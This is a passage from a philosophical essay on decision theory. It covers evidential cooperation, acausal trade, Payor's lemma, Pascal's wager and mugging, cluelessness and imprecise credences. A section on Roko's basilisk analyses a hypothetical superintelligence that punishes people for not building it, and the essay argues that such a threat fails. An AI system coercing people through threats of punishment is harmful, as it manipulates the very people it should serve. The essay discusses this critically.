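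Binding a successor raises a related problem. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which a player can pay $1 to send the other $10. One program always defects. The other cooperates whenever it calculates that its correlation with its counterpart makes this worthwhile. Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Bob chooses the second program. If she chose it too, it would calculate an expected gain of 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and cooperate. But she believes that her own choice of program is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what his program will do, so she expects the cooperating program only to cost her $1 and chooses the one that defects. Finnveden suspects that, in general, an agent that follows EDT wants its successor to help those with whom the agent itself was correlated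 when it chose the successor, rather than those with whom the successor is correlated.

This matters for Nguyen and Aldred's recommendation to try to make powerful AI systems practise ECL. By Finnveden's reasoning, people have an evidential reason to do this only if their decision now is correlated with those of other civilisations, and Nguyen and Aldred think it is. They describe a civilisation that makes a genuine attempt as joining a group of civilisations that do the same, all of which benefit from the ones that succeed. A half-hearted attempt would be evidence that the others' attempts are half-hearted too.

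On Buhler's question about values, Nguyen and Aldred agree that accepting ECL may not be enough to link two agents, and that the links may reach only those with similar information and similar ways of deciding. But they think even a narrow group might have values roughly typical of a much larger one, such as all civilisations that evolved, together with their digital descendants. Buhler denies this, and they offer it only as a possibility. Their practical advice depends less on this possibility. They suggest leaving the details to future people and for now choosing acts that probably help a wide range of agents without giving up much, such as making AI systems cooperative or taking a more pluralistic view of morality. If an act sets back the altruist's own goals by 1 unit instead of 10, w needs to be only 0.05 in the calculation above. However, she may often already have good reason to do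 acts that require such small sacrifices, and then ECL changes little.

### When it pays to look for evidence

An altruist who is unsure about d could also try to learn more before she acts. The last section described research that changed which agents were correlated. Finnveden looks at evidence that only improves an agent's estimate of the correlation, without changing the decision itself. He sets aside cases in which one agent predicts another, so two agents can be correlated only because they reason alike.

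In his simplest case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. For a small fee, each can also press a button that shows whether they reason alike. If they do, d is 0.5, and otherwise it is 0.1. Let p be their shared credence that they reason alike. Before the fee, each expects

- Pay without looking: p × (0.5 × $3 − $1) + (1 − p) × (0.1 × $3 − $1) = $0.50p − $0.70(1 − p)
- Look, and pay only if they reason alike: $0.50p

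| p | Pay without looking | Look first | Highest fee worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −$0.34 | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| 0.5 | −$0.10 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| 0.8 | $0.26 | $0.40 | $0.14 |

If paying without looking would lose money, looking is worthwhile only if the fee is less than the whole gain from looking, since Alice could do nothing instead. In this case, EDT agrees with common sense that evidence is worth buying if it is cheap and could change the decision.

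On average, looking leaves the link as strong as it was. If p is 0.5, Alice's d is 0.3 before she presses the button and either 0.5 or 0.1 afterwards, with equal probability. Finnveden shows that, under his assumptions, evidence leaves expected influence unchanged unless the evidence is the agent's own choice or something that choice causes. If Alice took her own choice as given, she would conclude that nobody else's decision could be evidence about it, and she would lose her reason to cooperate.

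The results are stranger when influence runs in only one direction. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks that her choice has a d of 0.5 with Bob's and 0 with Carol's. Bob thinks the same about Carol and Alice respectively, and Carol about Alice and Bob. These beliefs could be reasonable if each had already seen evidence about what one of the others did. If Alice sends money to Bob, this is evidence that Bob sends money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends it to Carol, this is evidence that Bob sends money to her, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. She should therefore help the person who thinks they can influence her, even though she has no influence on that person.

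The same is true of the evidence she should look for. In a variant, each d of 0.5 means that the influence is equally likely to be total or absent. Anyone can pay $0.10 to learn which it is for one of the three.

| Alice's policy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Pay Carol without looking | $0.50 |
| Pay Carol only if Alice influences Bob | $0.15 |
| Pay Carol only if Carol influences Alice | $0.90 |

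The second policy does badly because Bob would adopt it too and pay Alice only if he influences Carol, which halves what Alice receives. Under the third policy, Bob pays Alice only if she influences him, which is the only case where her choice affects what she expects from him. So Alice should find out who can influence her rather than whom she can influence. Finnveden admits he still finds this puzzling. *Asymmetric ECL* explains that choosing a joint policy requires estimating how much influence the other agents think they have on oneself and on each other. An altruist would then need the distant agents' own estimates of d, which may differ from hers even if nobody has made a mistake.

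Another oddity is that agents who disagree about how correlated they are can in effect bet on it. Suppose that in the two-person case Alice's p is 0.1 and Bob's is 0.5. If both look and pay only when they reason alike, Alice expects $0.05 and Bob $0.25 before the fee. If instead Alice pays when they reason alike and Bob pays when they don't, and these count as matching choices, Alice expects 0.9 × 0.1 × $3 − 0.1 × $1 = $0.17, and Bob still expects $0.25. Finnveden suspects that such bets require agents with different priors, not just different evidence.

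The button could stand for two kinds of discovery. Alice might learn a fact about Bob, such as which algorithm he uses. Or she might already know all the relevant facts but be unsure what value of d they justify, in which case the button shows what she would conclude after enough reflection. Finnveden warns that the second kind is hard to fit into standard probability theory. An altruist thinking about unobservable agents can learn a little about them from general knowledge of how minds evolve or how people build them. But most of her uncertainty is about what the facts justify, and two careful people might still settle on different numbers after long reflection.

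## Offers and threats from agents who may not exist

In acausal trade, two agents who never interact each do something for the other, relying on a model of what the other would do. Unlike ECL, which requires no detailed model of anyone, acausal trade requires a particular partner, or at least a particular kind of partner, whose behaviour the trader can predict.

Suppose that civilisation A cares about the welfare of animals, and that civilisation B, too far away ever to reach, cares about having large spirals carved into rock. A trade between them would go like this:

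1. From general knowledge of physics and evolution, A concludes that a civilisation like B probably exists, and works out what B wants and what it could do for animals. B does the same for A.
2. A predicts what B would do if B expected A to carve spirals, and what B would do if it expected A not to. B makes the matching predictions about A.
3. Each pays its side only if its model says that the other would pay in return and otherwise would not.
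4. A carves the spirals, B looks after its animals, and neither ever learns whether the other did its part.

The condition in step 3 is strict. If B would help animals whatever A did, or would never help them, A would gain nothing by carving spirals.

The predictions could also go round in a circle, because what A expects of B depends on what B expects of A. If each civilisation ran a complete simulation of the other, that simulation would contain a simulation of the first, and so on without end. The AI researcher Andrew Critch points out that the two sides could avoid this by proving things about each other instead. One way to do so uses a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "A and B both cooperate", and let □ mean "it is provable that". Suppose both sides cooperate if they can prove that x would be true if x were provable. It follows that they do cooperate:

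1. If x is true, then it is also true that x holds if provable: x → (□x → x).
2. So if x is provable, that conditional is provable too: □x → □(□x → x).
3. If the conditional is provable, both sides cooperate, because that is how they decide: □(□x → x) → x.
4. Lines 2 and 3 together give □x → x.
5. Line 4 now has a proof, so □(□x → x).
6. Lines 3 and 5 give x.

The lemma removes the endless regress, since the argument stops after six lines. However, line 3 states a fact about how both sides make decisions. Two computer programs could establish this fact by reading each other's code, but civilisations that never meet can't, and the lemma doesn't explain how else A could learn B's decision rule.

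### When one side can check

A trade is less strange if one side can later verify it. Suppose an altruist can pay $10 to seal rare seeds in a vault. There is a 10 percent chance that a society in the far future will want the seeds and would thank her by spending $300 on a cause she supports. She will be long dead, but the society can open the vault to check for the seeds. Her expected gain is 0.1 × $300 − $10 = $20, and paying is rational under CDT because the seeds would cause the society to spend the $300.

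Now suppose that the society is permanently out of her reach. It can't open the vault, so it spends the $300 if it predicts that she stored the seeds. If its prediction is right with probability a, whichever she does, her expected gain under EDT is

0.1 × (a − (1 − a)) × $300 − $10 = $30 × (2a − 1) − $10

which is positive only if a is above two-thirds. CDT tells her to keep her $10 at every value of a.

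Sceptics doubt that a could be much above one half. A society that has never heard of the altruist can reason only about the vast range of people who might exist, and even a superintelligence could not work out what each of them would decide. The altruist knows just as little about the society. Defenders rightly reply that all trade involves uncertainty and that even a weak signal can justify a low enough price, but at a = 0.51 the price would have to be below 60 cents. Copies of one AI system are a much easier case, because each already has an accurate model of the other.

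### Norms that many agents might share

Critch thinks it is a mistake to focus on bargains with a single partner. Few civilisations are likely to care about rock spirals, so an altruist does better to ask what a very wide range of civilisations would want from each other. If she provides that, many of them at once have a reason to reciprocate. Civilisations could also refuse some kinds of trade, much as countries impose embargoes, and so influence which norms the others accept. Critch calls the norms that this reasoning would support "acausal normalcy".

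Critch's main candidate is respect for boundaries, a term he applies to cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. On a cosmic scale, aliens should get people's consent before visiting Earth, and a distant civilisation should get it before filling this part of the universe with copies of itself. Critch expects such norms to be widely acceptable because beings that can reflect on norms need boundaries to exist. He also expects the norms to permit survival, since most species that exist want to survive.

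Critch doesn't argue for the choice of boundaries in detail, and his examples all come from Earth. A civilisation that was confident of being the most powerful anywhere would also have little to gain from a norm of consent. But his conclusions are modest. He thinks that moral philosophers have long been doing roughly this kind of reasoning, and that the results mostly support familiar values such as honesty and non-violence. He doubts that AI systems would discover these norms and obey them automatically.

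### Threats and Roko's basilisk

An agent that can offer a benefit based on a prediction can also threaten harm in the same way. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, named after the LessWrong user who described it in 2010. He imagined a future superintelligence that would punish people who had known it might exist but had not helped to build it. People who foresaw the punishment might work harder to build the system. Those who had never heard of the idea would be safe, since a threat cannot motivate someone unaware of it. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which made it famous.

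Such a threat gives someone a reason to comply only under several conditions:

- The agent exists, or will exist, and can harm her or something she cares about.
- She can work out what it demands.
- It can predict whether she would give in, and threatens her only if she probably would.
- It would really carry out the punishment, although by then her choice is fixed.
- Other agents are not about equally likely to punish her for complying.

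The fourth condition is doubtful for the basilisk. Once the superintelligence exists, punishing people can't change when it was built, so a system that follows CDT would not punish anyone. An updateless system might keep to a policy of punishment that would have been useful to adopt earlier. But the system did not exist when the threat had to work, so it could not have adopted a policy then. Its builders chose how it would make decisions, and people who fear punishment have no reason to build a system that punishes them.

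The third condition gives her a reason to refuse on principle. Suppose the agent gains 10 units if a threat works and loses 1 unit if it carries out a punishment. If she gives in with probability r, the expected value of a threat to the agent is 10r − (1 − r), which is positive only if r is above 1/11. If she reliably refuses, the agent therefore has no reason to threaten her. This protection fails against an agent that can't predict her, enjoys punishing people or has committed to making threats whatever the response.

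Critch has proved theorems about when such agents could cooperate. He believes that no powerful hazard of this kind remains once people think clearly about it, and he blames the distress the topic has caused some people on a habit of dwelling on the worst cases.

The last condition matters most for expected value, because a different superintelligence might punish people for helping the basilisk. One reply is that some possible minds are much more likely to exist than others, since people will build AI systems to do useful work. But a system built for useful work has no obvious reason to punish people either for helping the basilisk or for not helping it.

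### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal gave the original argument for taking such an offer seriously. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, presents it in the following table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

In Pascal's wager, wagering for God means taking up a way of life that fosters belief. If p is the probability that God exists, wagering for God has an expected value of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₂, where f₂ is the finite payoff if God does not exist. This expected value is infinite for any p above zero, while the expected value of wagering against God is finite. Pascal concludes that a rational person wagers for God however unlikely God's existence seems.

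The table leaves out every other god. *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* (Pasternack 2012) traces this objection to Diderot and Voltaire in the eighteenth century. Diderot remarked that "an Imam could reason just as well this way". Later critics invented gods to make the same point, including one who saves only people who wear purple slippers indoors. A god who saves only sceptics is a more serious rival, because anyone who wagers for Pascal's God gives up the chance of the reward for sceptics.

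For finite stakes, the objection has a simple general form. Suppose that one possible agent rewards an act by X with probability p, and another punishes the same act by X with probability q. The expected value of the act, before its cost, is

pX − qX = (p − q)X

The size of the reward therefore can't settle whether to do the act. It multiplies any difference between p and q, even one that comes from a careless guess. In the table, p and q differ by one in a million.

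| X | If p is larger | If q is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | +1 | −1 |
| 1 billion | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| 1 trillion | +1,000,000 | −1,000,000 |

If the act means giving up 10 units, it isn't worth doing for a million, whichever of p and q is larger. For a billion, whether it is worth doing depends on which is larger. For a trillion, it is worth doing if p exceeds q by only one part in a hundred billion. Hardly anyone could judge so small a difference, as with the Good and Evil Twins. Whether it is rational in this position to treat p and q as equal is a separate question.

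Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, derives the same kind of condition for religious belief. He represents the value of salvation by H, an arbitrarily large finite number. Christian belief then beats non-belief only if

p(Christian-favouring god) − p(sceptic-favouring god) > f/H

where f stands for all the ordinary costs and benefits. Since f/H is practically zero, the choice depends on which god is more probable. Duncan therefore rejects what he calls the ambitious version of the objection, which holds that any non-zero chance of a sceptic-favouring god is enough to defeat the Wager. If one god had a probability of 0.00002 and the other 0.00001, believing in the first would be overwhelmingly better.

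In his modest version, Duncan claims that nobody can tell which is more probable. He thinks scripture is some evidence, though extremely weak, for a god who favours Christians. On the other side, he finds it unjust for a god to save or reject people because of innocent beliefs, but a little less unjust if the god rewards a virtue, such as the one non-believers show when they refuse to believe without sufficient evidence. He thinks human judgement is too imprecise to weigh these considerations against each other when both probabilities are a tiny fraction of 1 percent. A reader who thinks more highly of scripture could reject this assessment and still accept his condition.

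### Which possibilities deserve to count

Some defenders of the Wager dismiss invented gods because simpler hypotheses deserve more credence. This works fairly well against a god who requires slippers of one exact shade of purple. It doesn't work against a god who rewards doubters, since that hypothesis is about as simple as a god who rewards believers. A larger reward can also make up for a god's lower probability, unless that probability is zero. A god who is a million times less probable but offers a reward a million times as large contributes the same amount to the calculation.

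The philosopher Jeff Jordan instead argues that we may ignore hypotheses without a living tradition behind them, because generations of intelligent people have examined the major religions while nobody has examined the slipper god. Pasternack replies that earlier thinkers may have been as clever as people today but knew much less. For example, Thomas Aquinas argued that motion requires a first mover, an argument that the principle of inertia later undermined. A long tradition also held that the stars were glimpses of Heaven and that demons caused disease. Survival through centuries of debate is therefore weak evidence for a belief, and non-believers have little reason to use it to decide which hypotheses to ignore. In any case, neither the basilisk nor a superintelligence that punishes its helpers has such a tradition.

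Pasternack tries to defend the Wager without outside evidence by arguing that a person who takes wagering seriously can't choose certain gods. He proposes four tests:

- **Stability.** A trickster god who rewards followers on a whim offers no fixed outcome to put in the table.
- **Difference in outcomes.** Nothing is gained by betting on a god who saves everyone, since the bet can't change the result.
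- **Trust in reasoning.** A person can't sensibly bet on a deceiver who corrupts all her calculations, including the one that led her to bet on him.
- **A just universe.** If Immanuel Kant was right that practical reasoning presupposes a just universe, a person who reasons about what to do can't choose a god who damns good people over their footwear.

The second test is sound, because a god who saves everyone adds the same amount to every option. The last two tests show at most that a wagerer can't wholeheartedly accept certain hypotheses. She could still give the slipper god a small chance of existing and wear purple slippers as insurance, without believing that slippers matter. To justify ignoring such a god, she would need a reason to think him improbable or to expect an equally likely god with the opposite demand. The last test also depends on Kant's disputed view of practical reason,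 as Pasternack acknowledges.

### When the reward is infinite

Hájek argues that Pascal's reasoning fails even if there is only one possible god. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. If F is the finite expected value of wagering against God, her plan is worth

½ × ∞ + ½ × F = ∞

On Pascal's premises, wagering for God has infinite expected value, and so does wagering for God only if a one-in-a-million lottery ticket wins. Hájek adds that someone who ignores the argument and goes for a beer still has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a beer has infinite expected value too. Every act is then equally good, and Pascal's premises don't single out wagering for God.

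The philosopher George Schlesinger proposes that people break ties by choosing the option with the greatest chance of the prize. Hájek finds this rule plausible but notes that Pascal's own argument doesn't contain it. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, describe another repair, which is to use a kind of infinite value that shrinks when multiplied by one half. A 0.9 chance of salvation is then better than a 0.1 chance, as it should be. But such a value also grows when something is added to it, so something could be better than salvation, which Pascal believed to be the best thing possible. Some writers therefore give up that part of his theology. The problem wouldn't arise for offers from distant civilisations, since nobody has to believe that what they offer is the best thing possible.

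A large enough finite reward can also persuade everyone with a credence above zero. Any real audience is finite, so some member has the lowest credence above zero. If that credence is one in a trillion and wagering means giving up 10 units, a reward of more than 10 trillion units is enough. But this version again faces the objection that a rival might punish the same act.

In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, the philosopher Graham Oppy examines a more ambitious proposal by the philosopher Paul Bartha. Bartha measures every outcome relative to the best one, so salvation counts as 1 and all finite outcomes count as 0. Wagering outright is then worth p and tossing the coin is worth p/2, which deals with Hájek's objection. To deal with rival gods, Bartha requires credences to be stable under a rule that raises the credence in any god whose wager has above-average expected value.

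Suppose the only candidates are a jealous god, who saves only those who wager on him, and a very nice god, who saves everyone. If each starts with a credence of 0.5, wagering on the jealous god is worth 1 and wagering on the nice god is worth 0.5, for an average of 0.75. The rule raises the credence in the jealous god to 0.5 × 1/0.75 = 0.67, then to 0.86, and then closer and closer to 1.

The same rule gives bad results with two jealous gods. If a person's credences in them are p and 1 − p, the rule changes the first to p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). With repeated use, a credence of 0.51 rises to 0.52 and then towards certainty, while one of 0.49 falls towards zero. A small and perhaps groundless lead therefore grows into complete conviction. The rule also lets what the person would like to gain determine which gods she believes exist, which is hard to accept in a rule about evidence.

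### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 for a version of the problem with finite stakes. In Bostrom's later telling, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with twice the money. Pascal refuses, saying the chance of the mugger keeping any such promise is one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. By Pascal's own estimate, the offer has an expected value of 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 times the wallet's contents, so he should accept.

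Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable. This protects him only if his credence falls at least as fast as the offer grows, because the mugger can always name a larger number. Suppose the credence falls with the square root of the number of lives on offer. An offer of a million lives then has a probability of one in a thousand and an expected value of 1,000 lives, while an offer of a trillion has a probability of one in a million and an expected value of a million lives.

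The economist Robin Hanson suggested a way to make the credence fall as fast as the stakes grow. If one person has the power to decide the fate of N others, people with that power can be at most about one in N of the population. Before hearing any evidence, a person should therefore assign a credence of no more than about 1/N to having that power. This reduction is known as the leverage penalty. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, the chance of having the power to affect 10ⁿ people is then roughly 1 in 10ⁿ, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

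Let s be the credence that the rest of the mugger's story deserves, apart from the penalty. The expected number of lives saved by paying him is

N × (1/N) × s = s

If s is one in a million, paying him $5 works out to $5 million per expected life saved, whether he offers to save a thousand people or 10⁵⁰.

The main objection to the penalty, which Yudkowsky states in *Pascal's Muggle*, is that it seems wrong for any credence to be so low that spectacular evidence makes no noticeable difference. In his example, a stranger asks for $5 and offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The penalty puts the probability of this below one in a googolplex. The stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Suppose this is a trillion times more likely if his story is true than if it is false. That removes only 12 of the 10¹⁰⁰ zeros from the odds against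 him, so the listener should still be practically certain that he is lying.

The spectacle would, however, change what she should do, because it would raise the expected number of lives saved by a factor of a trillion, from one-millionth to one million. She should then hand over the $5 while remaining practically certain that the offer is false. Yudkowsky found this state of mind unsatisfactory but saw no better way to assign prior probabilities to such offers. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* accepts that evidence can make a long shot worth taking in this way, but still considers extreme confidence that the mugger is wrong the most promising way to justify refusing him.

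The penalty also applies only to claims of influence over many people, so a mugger could avoid it by threatening one listener with a googolplex of years of pain. It doesn't clearly weaken the arguments about correlated agents in earlier sections, either. Hanson argues that few people can have unusual power over many others. But if a billion agents are correlated with each other, each one's choice is evidence about all the rest, so being in that position is not unusual.

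### Probabilities without evidence

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, criticises a similar pattern of argument about the long-term future. Some writers defend spending to prevent human extinction by appealing to the "time of perils" hypothesis that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. When critics call the hypothesis poorly supported, defenders often answer that even a 1 percent chance of it would make the stakes enormous. Thorstad objects that they give no substantial new evidence for the 1 percent figure.

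Thorstad argues that anyone can invent an extreme scenario, and gives the example of a "time of carols" in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas songs. The sensible response is to say that the scenario is very implausible, rather than to invent an equally extreme future full of Christmas cheer. Thorstad would be comfortable giving the carols scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. More generally, he argues that countless strong claims about the future exclude each other, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. A claim with no good evidence should also start with a tiny probability, and its supporters have to argue for anything higher.

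If an argument depends on several doubtful claims, each with a 1 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, then each claim cuts the expected value by a factor of 100. A dozen such claims would reduce the expected value of a benefit of 10³⁰ lives to a million lives.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad had criticized, replied that he had used the 1 percent only to illustrate how expected value works. He argued that high stakes can make even an improbable hypothesis matter, so a critic has to show that its probability is negligible. Chappell also allowed for scenarios that reverse the stakes and cancel them out, but he found the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. He denied that Thorstad's low starting probabilities are the default that others must argue against, since reasonable people disagree about what is implausible. Thorstad answered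 that he leaves exact probabilities out of his papers because his arguments don't establish them, and that he prefers to let readers draw their own conclusions.

In the same exchange, a commenter, David Mathers, gave a reason for treating the two scenarios differently. People generally don't want humanity to die out, so they will probably try to reduce the risk, whereas hardly anyone will ever want compulsory carols. An acausal offer needs this kind of evidence. A trade requires a partner that exists, wants something the altruist can provide, can predict her and would reciprocate. If each of these has a 1 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of a trade is one in 100 million, before she considers agents that want the opposite. General knowledge of how minds evolve gives some reason to expect that more agents would reward help than punish it, but much less reason to expect an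 agent that punishes people for failing to build it.

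## Equal weights, unknown weights and what to do with them

Several of the arguments so far rely on two unknown quantities cancelling out. An altruist who can't tell whether Good Twins outnumber Evil Twins sets p at 0.5, and people who raise the many-gods objection often let opposite demands offset each other. Buhler's default, to carry on as if one had never heard of ECL, works in much the same way, because it gives the unpredictable values of distant agents no weight in either direction. But not knowing which of two things is more likely is different from believing they are equally likely. That belief can settle a decision, so it needs its own justification.

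### The partition problem

The usual reason for equal weights is the principle of indifference. It gives each possibility equal credence, so its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, gives the example of someone about to draw a single-coloured book from a shelf. The principle gives red a credence of 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/n if they are the n colours the book might have.

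The same thing happens when an altruist asks whether a given correlated agent is a Good Twin. Suppose she has imagined forty possible agents of three types: six evolved beings that care about each other's welfare, four AI systems that share the evolved beings' values, and thirty AI systems whose goals would destroy what she cares about. She counts the first two types as Good Twins and the third as Evil Twins. The shortest descriptions of the three types take 3, 5 and 4 bits, and one common way of favouring simple hypotheses halves the credence for each extra bit.

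Let q be her credence that any given correlated agent is a Good Twin. For a million such agents with d = 0.01, the expected K is 10,000 × (2q − 1).

| What gets equal credence | q | Expected K | Verdict at 10% credence in EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides, Good and Evil | 1/2 | 0 | Both boxes |
| The three types | 2/3 | 3,333 | One box |
| The forty possible agents | 1/4 | −5,000 | Both boxes |
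| Descriptions of equal length | 5/7 | 4,286 | One box |

The numbers are invented, but each row applies the same principle to the same lack of evidence. Even the count by type depends on how she defines the types. If she splits the destructive systems into those built as weapons and those that escaped their makers' control, q falls from 2/3 to 1/2. An altruist who settles on one half has therefore chosen to count sides, and her lack of evidence doesn't justify that choice.

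Many philosophers have responded to this problem by giving up the principle. Greaves thinks they go too far. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a credence of 1/2. Statisticians also start from evenly spread credences when they interpret medical trials, so a person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following her doctor's advice about a test result. Greaves concludes that some restricted version of the principle must be true. Nobody knows how to state it in general, but she thinks people can still recognise clear cases.

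### Simple and complex cluelessness

Her clear case is the remote effects of everyday acts. Someone who stops to help an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some of them conceive that day. Everything those children and their descendants do is then an effect of the stop. These effects almost certainly matter more than the help itself, and they are very unlikely to actually cancel out, because the size of the sum of many independent gains and losses tends to grow with the square root of their number.

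The unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exactly parallel and equally plausible story in which walking on does. Greaves thinks equal credences are the right response to this "simple" cluelessness, so only the foreseeable effects affect expected value.

Complex cluelessness arises when someone has some reasons to think that one act's remote effects would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think the reverse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators mainly count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that the world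 has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments lack the symmetry that justified equal credences. According to Greaves, no plausible principle requires a credence of 1/2 just because the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. It is hard to keep a case simple. The old woman might be on her way to vote, and the people behind her might miss a train, so a little thought soon produces a few reasons on each side that have no equal counterpart on the other.

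Distant agents can look like a case of simple cluelessness. If we take a full description of a Good Twin and reverse everything the agent wants, we get a description of an Evil Twin who reasons in the same way, and it is about as long as the original. Every possible Good Twin has such a counterpart, and the altruist has observed neither. Her position then resembles that of the person at the roadside, who has two parallel stories and no reason to favor either.

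However, the two descriptions may not be equally plausible. The altruist has reason to expect more Good Twins because of evolution, but she also has reason to fear the opposite because there could be vast numbers of artificial minds with destructive goals. These reasons differ in kind, and there is no common scale for weighing them. This closely fits Greaves's description of complex cluelessness.

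The right description seems to depend on what the altruist wants. If her aim is as arbitrary as having people wear purple slippers indoors, she has no reason to expect more agents for it than against it, and cancelling is reasonable. If she wants people to live and be happy, she does have reasons, and treating the two sides as exactly balanced is an assumption. She can't defend that assumption by saying the reasons are weak, because in the million-agent example even a very slight lean towards Good Twins changes the verdict.

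### Ranges of credence

If neither one half nor any other number is justified, the altruist might instead use an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities rather than a single one. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and someone watching has to say how likely it is that the next item will be more toothpaste. She can't calculate the answer as she could for a complicated question about dice, because her evidence doesn't support any particular number. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) says that a precise number would be arbitrary in cases like this, and that a set reflects the evidence better because the evidence is compatible with many probabilities.

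If p ranges from 0.49 to 0.51 in the million-agent example, expected K ranges from −4 to +4. At 10 percent credence in EDT, the case for one box ranges from −2.64 to 4.40 and the case for both boxes is 0.90, so the verdict is undetermined.

The two options are not tied, because the altruist still can't choose between them after a dose is added to everyone's box A. If they were exactly equal, the extra dose would be enough to favour taking both boxes. With two doses in everyone's box A, the case for both boxes rises to 1.80, but the case for one box still ranges from −2.34 to 3.90.

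The main decision rules for imprecise credences apply to the original case as follows.

- Maximality permits an act unless some other act is at least as good on every probability in the set and better on at least one. One box is better at p = 0.51 and both boxes are better at p = 0.49, so maximality permits either.
- E-admissibility permits an act if it is best on at least one probability in the set. It also permits either.
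- Maximin requires the act whose lowest expected value is highest. Both acts do worst at p = 0.49, since more people die whatever she does if Evil Twins are the majority. Taking both boxes is better at that value, so maximin requires it.

*Bringing philosophy and IP into conversation* (Konek 2024) gives versions of maximality and E-admissibility for EDT ("IP" stands for imprecise probability). Kollin and colleagues adopt maximality. Maximin gives definite advice only because it ignores everything but the pessimistic end of the range. If the altruist's range for p ran from 0.49 to 0.9, the case for one box would reach 142 at the top, but under maximin she would still take both boxes.

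Greaves doubts that a permissive rule like maximality explains why cluelessness is so uncomfortable. People don't agonise when they know that two options are equally good, and a rule that permits both options seems to put the altruist in the same position. A stricter rule would forbid any act that some alternative beats under even one probability assignment. Both of the altruist's options are wrong under that rule, but she could still choose between them arbitrarily, so Greaves thinks it explains the discomfort no better. Greaves prefers to say it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. The altruist wants to do what is permissible and has to act, but there is no fact about whether each option is permissible to guide her. This describes the difficulty well, though it doesn't help her decide.

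### When causal decision theory has no number to use

Maximality and E-admissibility can permit different options when an agent has three to choose from. The philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells use a reliable predictor called the Frustrater to argue against CDT. An agent can take a red box, a blue box or an envelope containing $40. The Frustrater put $100 in the blue box if it predicted that she would take the red one, $100 in the red box if it predicted the blue one, and $50 in each box if it predicted the envelope. Taking the envelope seems rational, because it always contains $40 and people who take a box nearly always find it empty.

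CDT can't recommend it. Let r, b and e be the agent's credences that the Frustrater predicted the red box, the blue box and the envelope. The causal expected values of the boxes are

- Red box: $100b + $50e
- Blue box: $100r + $50e

Since r, b and e add up to 1, these two values add up to $100. So at least one box is worth $50 or more, whatever the agent believes.

A causal decision theorist can reply that the evidence doesn't support any particular values of r, b and e. The Frustrater's track record shows how likely each prediction is given each choice, but not how likely each prediction is overall. The philosopher Scott Sturgeon has an example with the same structure. A box holds an unknown mixture of coloured balls, including exactly three blue ones, one of which has a red spot. If a ball is drawn at random, the probability that it has a spot, given that it is blue, is 1/3, but nobody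 could say how likely it is to have a spot overall. If the agent shouldn't have precise credences about the prediction, CDT's formula gives no result, so it doesn't imply that taking the envelope is irrational.

Whatever her credences, some box still beats the envelope. But which box does so depends on her credences, so neither is better than the envelope regardless of what she believes. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, taking both boxes is better on every credence, so a causal decision theorist can recommend it without assigning a credence. CDT's margin of one life in Moral Newcomb likewise doesn't depend on credences, so the reply doesn't change that part of the Wager's calculation.

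How the agent should respond to the Frustrater then depends on her decision rule for imprecise credences. If her set of credences is wide, maximin recommends the envelope, since either box might be worth almost nothing. Maximality permits taking the envelope or either box. E-admissibility forbids the envelope, because no assignment of credences makes it the best option.

The weak point of the reply is that an agent usually has some idea of what she is about to do, which is evidence about the prediction. If she expects to take the red box, she should think that the money is in the blue one, which is a reason to switch. The causal decision theorist James Joyce thinks that her deliberation should settle with each box equally likely. Each is then worth $50 and CDT recommends either over the envelope, so the challenge returns. To avoid this, a causal decision theorist has to hold the disputed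 view that people shouldn't base a choice on predictions of that same choice. Even then, CDT gives no advice in this case unless its defender adds a rule such as maximin.

### The case for a single number

Critics of imprecise credences object that if an altruist's credences about remote effects are wide ranges, maximality permits almost anything she might do. Greaves describes an alternative on which rational people always have precise credences, however they arrive at them, and choose by expected value. Two altruists with the same evidence might then choose differently, but each would have a way to decide.

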